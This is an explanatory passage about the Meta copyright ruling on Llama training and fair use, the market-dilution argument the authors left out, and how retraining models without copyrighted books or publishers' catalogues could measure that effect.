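The court did not have to choose between the two views. In June 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta on the claim about training, and held that lost licence fees for this kind of use do not count as market harm, whether or not a market for such licences exists. He thought the authors had neglected a much better argument, that models trained on copyrighted books can flood the market with competing books. That harm should be assessed by comparing the present situation with "a world where LLMs weren't trained on copyrighted books", but the authors had presented no evidence on this comparison.

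That comparison requires removing a group of works. This could be done by retraining Llama once without any copyrighted books, for about $100 million, or by training a small model a few dozen times, for a few thousand dollars per run. Either would show more about the effect of books than an exact influence score for each of the plaintiffs' works, although someone would still have to find out whether the better model sells more novels.

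The ruling covers only the thirteen authors, and new cases have followed. Fortune (2026) reports that five publishers, including Hachette, Macmillan and Elsevier, sued Meta in May 2026, and that the company again answered that training can qualify as fair use. A publisher's catalogue is far larger than a book, so the effects of removing one might be large enough to measure. Retraining a small model without each of the five catalogues in turn would take six runs per seed, including one with all the data.
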